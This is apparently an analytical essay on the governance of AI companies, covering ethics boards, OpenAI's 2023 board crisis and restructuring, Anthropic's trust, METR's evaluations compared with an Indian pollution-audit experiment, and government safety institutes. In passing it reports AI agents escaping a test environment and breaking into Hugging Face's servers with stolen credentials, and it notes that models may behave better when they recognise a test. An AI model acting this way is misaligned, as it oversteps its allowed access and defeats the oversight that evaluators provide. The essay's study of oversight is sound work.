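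An office can pass the test and still take part in ethics washing. Biddle and colleagues describe three ways this happens: the office has too few resources for the size of the organization, the company skips it when a deadline is tight, or wrongdoers inside the company co-opt it. The first fits Meta best, since its Oversight Board decides 40 cases a year and cannot oversee platforms with billions of users. Meta's January 2025 changes resemble the second, except that Meta had never promised to consult the Board about them.

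The test is demanding. Biddle and colleagues accept that a powerless office may still do some good by making engineers think, but they say it remains symbolic. A bigger problem is that a company could find an ethics office hard to do without because it is good public relations. Their definition is meant to exclude such offices by requiring an ethics office to bring the company's work into line with ethical values, but outsiders would need inside information to tell which kind of office a company has.

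They expect an ethics office to gain power only under pressure from customers, governments, or people the company needs, such as investors and scarce staff. Klonick's account of Meta fits this. Around 2020 Zuckerberg feared regulation and saw the Board as protection against it. By 2025 he had a friendly president in Washington and needed the Board less. The trust and the binding rulings stayed in place while the Board's influence apparently shrank, another example of the gap between formal and actual independence.

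### Designing a stronger one

A company that wants its ethics board to be a real check on it has to decide what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions, and what resources it has. The three cases suggest which of these choices matter most.

An ethics board's responsibilities should include the company's riskiest decisions, which at an AI company are often about releasing a new model. A board that reviews releases in advance can prevent harm, whereas Meta's Oversight Board mostly rules on posts people have already seen. Ethics boards can also advise directors on research priorities and partnerships, or interpret the company's ethical principles in particular cases. Their advice works best when they report to the company's directors and some of those directors care about the subject.

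An internal ethics committee hears more and understands the company better, but managers can dismiss its members, as Twitter did with most of its ethical AI team in 2022. Members of an external board are safer from dismissal but see less. The board can partly make up for this with a right to request documents, contacts among employees and reports from the company's auditors. Relying on management alone is risky because management can delay, withhold or slant information.

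Board members need protection from removal for the substance of their decisions. A sensible rule allows removal only by a large majority and for listed reasons, such as a breach of the code of conduct. The board should choose its own new members, as Meta's does today. Even small procedural rules, such as a high quorum or a ban on the board calling its own urgent meetings, can keep it from acting in time.

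Ethics boards should be funded several years in advance and through an intermediary. Meta's trust is a good model, but its weakness is that it has only one donor. More donors would help, though a board funded by the whole industry could become reluctant to criticize it.

The hardest choice is whether to give the board any power of enforcement. If a company breaks a contract with its ethics board, a court will usually award compensation and let the company's decision stand, so even a written promise to consult might not have stopped Axon's announcement. Company law can give a board stronger rights, through the corporate charter or a special class of shares. Few companies want to give outsiders that much control, but Anthropic has issued shares that let an outside trust elect some of its directors, and OpenAI put a nonprofit's board in charge of its business. A board with no legal power can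 still publish its advice, and its members can resign publicly.

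## Boards with formal power over the company: OpenAI and Anthropic

Google and Axon could ignore their ethics boards because those boards had no legal power over the companies. OpenAI's board had about as much power over its company as the law allows. In November 2023 it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but five days later he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

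### OpenAI's original structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary business to raise money for computing and capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their stake for the earliest investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the business and owed its duty to the mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI warned investors to treat their money as something like a donation. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computers, had no seat on the board.

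The directors chose their own successors, and the outside directors owned no shares in the business, so formally nobody with a financial stake could remove them. But the board had shrunk from nine members to six during 2023. The insiders were Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were AI policy researcher Helen Toner, entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

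### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. In a public statement, they said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but they gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

Over the weekend investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. A plan to let employees sell some of their stock, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, now looked doubtful. The interim chief executive, Mira Murati, also wanted Altman back. Talks failed on Sunday night, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. They had also approached Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, about taking the job and merging the two companies, but he had declined.

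Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

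### A board that failed, or a board that lost

Critics fault the old board for giving employees no concrete reason for Altman's dismissal and for failing to prepare Microsoft or line up a lasting successor. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for the new board, found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also noted that the directors had moved fast, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

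The board's defenders say that it did its job and that people with money and staff overruled it. Toner later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures. If that is true, it is a sound reason to dismiss a chief executive even when no product is dangerous, because a board cannot oversee much if it cannot trust its main source of information. Her account also fits WilmerHale's finding about trust.

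The record supports part of each account. No court reversed the dismissal, so the directors' power was real. They reinstated Altman because nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. But the board's silence strengthened that threat, because employees heard a lot in Altman's favor and almost nothing against him. The dismissal might have survived if the directors had explained it well, though they would probably have needed damaging evidence they could publish, because the share sale would still have been in danger and Microsoft's offer would still have been open. The employees' motives are hard to separate, since many stood to gain from the sale and many also admired Altman.

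The review can't settle the matter because OpenAI reinstated Altman before investigating, the directors who oversaw the investigation were appointed as part of the deal for his return, and OpenAI published only a summary. But the review did confirm that the old board had been entitled to act, so it was not a whitewash.

### Holding a power and surviving its use

A legal power is usable if its holder can exercise it without being removed or having the decision reversed. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but it was not usable in this sense.

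Toner reportedly told executives that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission. But a collapse would not have stopped the work, because Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's technology and the staff would have continued there without a nonprofit overseeing them. If the board had held firm, it would have lost control of the work it was supposed to oversee.

Whether a body can use its formal power depends partly on who else can leave and whether it has allies. Peru's first ombudsman had won allies through routine complaints work, but OpenAI's outside directors had built no such following among the staff. Power is also easier to use for smaller actions. A board risks much less by delaying a product than by firing a popular chief executive, which is the most drastic step it can take.

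### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

The crisis started OpenAI's effort to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. A plan from December 2024 would have ended the nonprofit's control. Investors also had leverage, because the Japanese company SoftBank could cut its promised investment from up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

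The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in court. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. It completed the restructuring that October, turning the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the business. Delaware issued a "statement of no objection" (Fortune, 2025), and California said it would not go to court.

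The agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the main conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand fixes or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
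- The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board but may attend all its meetings and sees what its directors see.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for its shares.

The committee's power is more usable than the power the directors tried to use in 2023, because halting one model would not usually drive the whole staff to a competitor. The attorneys general, who have no shares to sell, are also allies of the Foundation. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* explains that they reserve the right to go to court if a dispute arises.

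But the two boards can still be largely the same people. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, must not sit on the company's board. The rest may serve on both, and those who do must take a yearly course on their duties to each. The Foundation also has a new reason to hesitate before halting a product, because much of its wealth is now its stake in the company, and a halt would leave it with less to give away. The committee also needs employees to pass on bad news, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made them less likely to do so.

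The conditions are not permanent either. The Foundation's board can give up its special shares, and the attorney general gets 21 days' notice in which to react but no automatic veto. One critic of the deal told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask for changes to the agreement if its structure got in the way of selling shares to the public.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control "is illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023, but that hardly refutes him because Altman was reinstated within five days.

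### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. A separate trust with no financial stake in the company elects directors to its board, and Anthropic has no parent nonprofit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three as time passed or the company raised more money.

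Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for that sale, divides votes and profits among five classes of stock. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, adds the final numbers for the board:

| Class | Held by | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects four of the seven directors (one seat needs an extra approval) | No |
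| F | The seven founders, jointly | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three | No |
| E | Other employees | Only certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public and other investors | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |

The trust has five seats. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote and must notify the company's nominating committee in advance. Terms last one year and are renewable without limit. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on the nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

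*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) names the four trustees in October 2026: Stubbs, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the security policy expert Richard Fontaine and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. A fifth, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. His move is a clear example of the revolving door, which gives trustees who might later want a job at the company a reason not to annoy its managers. One such move does not prove anything about how Cuéllar acted as a trustee.

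The trust has been slow to use its power. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* calculated from the 2024 charter that the trust could elect a majority of the board from November 2024. Its appointees first became a majority in April 2026, and one of them resigned the next month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the seat was still empty on October 7. This left the board evenly split between three trust appointees and three other directors, although the charter entitled the trust to a majority. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties.

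It also lacks anything like the OpenAI committee's right to halt a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and can elect and remove directors. Two of their appointees make up the board's safety and risk committee, which might handle a dispute over a single model. If those directors sided with management, the trustees would have to replace them, a step more like what OpenAI's board tried in 2023.

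Others can also override the trust. Under the 2024 charter, changing the trust's powers required a large stockholder vote and the approval of 75% of the board. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. In October, loops found no such override in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

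An override provides a way to stop trustees who choose one another if they go badly wrong, and an agreed procedure is better than a weekend revolt. But OpenAI's chief executive and loyal staff defeated its board, with Microsoft's help. The trust matters most when the founders and employees agree with each other and the trustees think they are wrong, and in that case the founders and employees can outvote the trustees.

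*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned before these filings that the trust agreement could leave the trustees without practical power, even if nobody intended it. The S-1 shows that they have some power. Public shareholders alone cannot remove the trust's directors, and if enough founders leave, the founders' special share will disappear and the trust will be the strongest single voter left. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but thinks its members seem better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety.

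Suppliers also have leverage over Anthropic through their contracts. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company but cannot vote on general matters, much as Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI. But Zinner reports that Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and that suppliers' contracts determine when it can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it misses rent. Zinner cautions that these rights alone are not evidence that any supplier has pressured the company.

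Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Anthropic's share sale brought in about $117 billion, and about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 30, 2026. If directors paused a dangerous model, the company could pay its suppliers for some months, but its employees could leave for a competitor the same week.

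## Evaluators and auditors who depend on the companies they check

A board can halt a dangerous AI model only if it knows the model is dangerous. Most of that information comes from the company's own staff, but some now comes from outside evaluators that test the company's models or review its safety claims. The company usually picks the evaluator, decides what it sees and keeps some control over what it publishes. Accountants and credit rating agencies have long worked on similar terms for the firms they judge. The best experiment on how such terms affect auditors' honesty took place among polluting factories in western India.

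### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, sample the wastewater and smoke, and report to the state pollution board. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 factories a year. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off firms that filed false reports.

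Factories, auditors and the board all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently never took all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to try other terms. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010 they left 240 factories, chosen at random, under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

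- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that firm.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

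The colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system, so the researchers could measure how often auditors lied there. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new terms cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

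The difference was large enough to affect how reliable a pass was. Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, while rechecks found that about 56% were. If auditors never failed a clean reading, a pass raised the chance that a reading was clean from 56% to only 66%. Under the new terms, a pass was correct about 92% of the time.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution and among the dirtiest factories. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the gap, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest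 factories had the most to fear from an honest report because the board kept its harshest penalties for the worst violations. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or power to about one factory in ten.

The same audit firms reported differently depending on the terms. In the second year, 15 firms had clients in both groups, and they reported worse readings for factories under the reformed terms than for the others. So the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

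The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, though, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because a factory can still bribe a well-paid auditor if no one rechecks the auditor's work, and auditors can still win clients by being lenient if factories choose them. Some false reporting continued after the reform, and most of the factories were textile plants in one Indian state. But the pattern also appears outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed most where the first agency had the most business at stake.

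### Getting into an AI company

Unlike the Gujarat auditors, METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, relies on donors for money. It sends them progress reports on the work they support (METR, 2026). It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. But donors who give to METR because they fear AI may welcome alarming findings more than reassuring ones.

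METR depends on the companies for access. No law gives it a right to see a developer's internal documents, so each review starts with an invitation from the company, which can decline to send another.

METR's access to Anthropic grew over a year. Anthropic had begun to write risk reports arguing that its own models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts and let METR interview staff. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. This time it saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

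The companies' power over what METR publishes has varied from one project to the next:

| METR's project | What METR saw | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Report on four companies, February to March 2026 | Non-public information from each | Withdraw partway through; remove or anonymize details about itself |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment case, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report, and nothing else | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
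| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The internal risk report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information, though METR could say that it had |

In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluators explain that they mentioned a company's cuts to the text only when they judged them highly relevant to their conclusions about risk. Some colorful details that supported the main findings were cut without a note. However, the companies received the nearly final draft a week before publication only as notice and had no right to approve it.

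The right to withdraw is more worrying than the right to redact. A company that expects a bad result can withdraw before there is one, so the published reviews may be more favorable on average than they would be if no company withdrew. METR could reduce this bias by naming every company that withdraws.

### The October 2026 review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behavior that the company did not intend. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, though Claude has no independence from the company.

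In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that this risk was low. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July 2026, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. If they are right, the risk will grow as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

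The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that its feedback led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. This is evidence against capture, because a sponsor that wanted only an endorsement would hardly have allowed that sentence. The reviewers could still have softened their criticism before anyone read a draft, to avoid a veto of the whole document, but the published review shows little sign of this.

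The missing examples are a bigger problem because readers learn that the public evidence makes Anthropic's monitoring look better than it is, but not by how much. They learn more from the review than from the company, but they still have to trust METR's claim.

METR had disagreed in public before. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR wrote that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion, which is a weaker charge than saying the conclusion was false. Anthropic was expected to revise the report, so METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them. Readers could then check whether and how the company's response had changed the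 evaluators' minds.

### Evidence that stayed private

On November 5, 2026, METR published a deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. The terms were better in one respect, because METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to report that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

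Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a respectable reason, because a METR publication that helped companies do research faster could worsen a race between them. But the reason applies most strongly to the most informative evidence, so it will keep the public from seeing the facts that would let them judge for themselves.

The study led to a disagreement about a warning threshold, the point at which Anthropic considers its models capable enough at research to call for more caution. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, and METR said its own researchers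 and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to interpret it.

When a report relies on evidence that readers cannot see, they can trust it only as far as they trust the people who saw that evidence. METR's independence therefore matters more than that of an ordinary auditor, whose working papers a court or regulator can demand.

### How independent METR is

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the access began in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require certain sensitive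 findings to be redacted.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no a month before the access began. Gyges argued that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' staff. Gyges noted that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

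METR's conduct since then weakens the first complaint, because evaluators who wanted to please their friends would not have called Anthropic's case far from adequate in October. Friendship can still lead to cultural capture, and working every day in the company's offices will bring the two groups closer. The psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, changing how auditors were paid and assigned made them more truthful, which is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers did not test the effect of friendships.

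The other two complaints still hold. Six people can read only a small part of what a large company produces, and they have to choose what to ask for. The comparison with banking fails because a bank supervisor works for a government, has legal powers over the bank and stays whether or not the bank likes the findings. METR can only embarrass Anthropic, which has made a public promise, by publishing a complaint or by saying so if Anthropic ends the arrangement.

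Anthropic has its own conditions for evaluators, which should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic is using SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Under a partnership with Anthropic, Accenture also trains its consultants to use Claude and sells services built on it. Accenture is far too large to depend on that business, so it probably meets the conditions, but it has more reason than METR to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

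### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs the company's employees to talk to it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August.

On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the alleged offense was sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later. Korbak wrote that he was told only that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR" was his job. The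 letter says Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI gave a different account, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no more detail, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

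Both accounts could be largely true. A researcher whose job is to brief an evaluator could sincerely think that sharing a document was part of that job while the company's lawyers disagreed. Companies need rules about what employees can share, and they would not let evaluators in at all if they expected every secret to leak. But OpenAI could have said publicly what employees may tell METR, and without a clear rule people will be cautious whatever happened here. The three researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. An evaluator learns the most from employees who mention things it did not know to ask about, and nervous employees will avoid those conversations.

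In the same month, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents, after tests that OpenAI had allowed. The case therefore does not show that the company has turned against outside scrutiny in general.

### Six companies are to hire auditors

So far, evaluators have mostly come in one at a time, by arrangement with a single company. The White House is now pushing several companies at once to hire evaluators. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on "super intelligence", the administration's name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

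The White House published the accord's first dates on December 3. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

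Oddly, the auditor is due a month before the standards. The standards are also the company's own, so an auditor can truthfully report full compliance even if the rules are weak. If the auditors also help write the standards, they will later be judging their own work.

The larger difficulty is that each company will hire its own auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. The old Gujarat system was in some ways stricter than the accord, since it required certificates, limited how long a firm could serve one factory and had a regulator that could close the factory, but auditors still falsified the results. Technology companies and their auditors may have more to lose from a scandal than a small audit firm in Surat, and many people would have reason to look for errors in a false safety report. But concern for their reputations did not stop the large credit rating agencies from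 giving top ratings to mortgage securities that soon collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis.

The companies could copy some of the Gujarat reforms without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund, let someone else assign the evaluators, and fix the fee in advance. They could also let a second evaluator reread a sample of the same internal files and publish any disagreement. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of METR's access that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Hugging Face has a stake in the answer, since it has been in early talks with Anthropic since October about becoming an evaluator, but repeatable tests do let others check the results.

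### The license question

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would not have required evaluators to have a license, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a different part, on overriding state laws, because the wording was not precise enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the draft stronger than the main bill in some ways and weaker in others, but doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

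There are decent arguments against licensing. Few organizations can evaluate an advanced model, and a demanding license might leave only large consulting firms in the market. The licensing body could also refuse licenses to critics, as governments on the UN's Committee on NGOs have refused consultative status to groups that criticize them.

Evidence from Gujarat gives some support to each side of the debate over licensing. All the auditors there held certificates that they had to renew every two years, yet many invented readings, so a license alone evidently does little. But the board could revoke the certificates, and Duflo and colleagues think the rechecks worked partly because auditors feared losing them. Without licenses, an evaluator that keeps approving unsafe models will lose some of its reputation but may gain clients.

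### Where the comparison with Gujarat breaks down

The limit for airborne particles in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Two people using the same equipment to sample the same chimney within days of each other should have got similar numbers, so a large gap was good evidence that one of them had made something up. AI risk has no comparable measurement, and Anthropic's case that its models are safe is a chain of claims about what they can do, what goals they might have and how well the company monitors them. METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same evidence about automated research and were unsure whether a threshold had been crossed. Without a true reading to compare against, a recheck can show that two evaluators disagree but not which of them is wrong, so there is no basis for awarding a bonus for accuracy.

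Some parts of an auditor's work are easier to check, such as finding out whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether its monitoring covers every model in use, and whether anyone acted on the alarms. Audits could start with these questions, and a second auditor could catch false answers. But people could mistake a clean report on these points for a finding that the models are safe, much as an A grade for a human rights commission can reflect the quality of its statutes more than its work.

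Gujarat's auditors announced their visits, so a factory could run its filters on the right day. Similarly, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual, even if no one at the company intends it. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own risk report and says it may happen more often than the company believes. The engineering colleges solved the problem in Gujarat by visiting factories unannounced. Evaluators can try something similar by studying how models behave in ordinary use inside a company, which is one of the better arguments for giving evaluators employee-like access.

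The honest reports in Gujarat also went to a pollution board that could disconnect factories' electricity, which is why the factories cut pollution. Under the accord, audits go to a committee of the company's own board, and a company that ignores its auditor breaks only a voluntary pledge. More truthful audits would still be worth having, since customers, investors and legislators could act on them. But the Gujarat result gives no reason to expect that truthful audits alone would change the companies' behavior.

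Finally, random assignment needs a large pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Only a handful of organizations have the expertise and security to examine the strongest AI models, and several of them specialize, as SecureBio does in biology. This scarcity gives a good evaluator some bargaining power, because a company that dropped METR would struggle to find a replacement with the same credibility. But evaluators also have a reason to avoid quarrels, because one that falls out with a leading AI developer has perhaps five others to approach, while a Gujarat audit firm that lost one factory had hundreds.

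## Government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to block them. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023. Taxpayers fund both, so neither has a client to please, and they should be more independent than METR, which relies on donors and on invitations from AI companies. But ministers can change the institutes' instructions at short notice, and both see unreleased models mainly because developers agree to share them.

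### Money, staff and access

The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American one belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. The American institute began under an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023, and it continued after President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Neither institute has a statute of its own, so either government could rename, redirect or close its institute without passing a law.

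Testers at both institutes try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. They also look for ways around its safeguards. They report their findings to the developer and sometimes to the public.

Congress gives the American center $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six to one because it also counts a $10 million federal loan to the American center, spread over two years. On either count, Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Its institute also has more than three times as many staff.

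In the United States, access to models depends on voluntary agreements with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out other leading developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The Miami Herald reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, when the center said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

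The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but it seems to get more done. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none that the Americans found. Developers write these documents, so some American findings may have stayed private, but the gap is about what one would expect from the two institutes' budgets.

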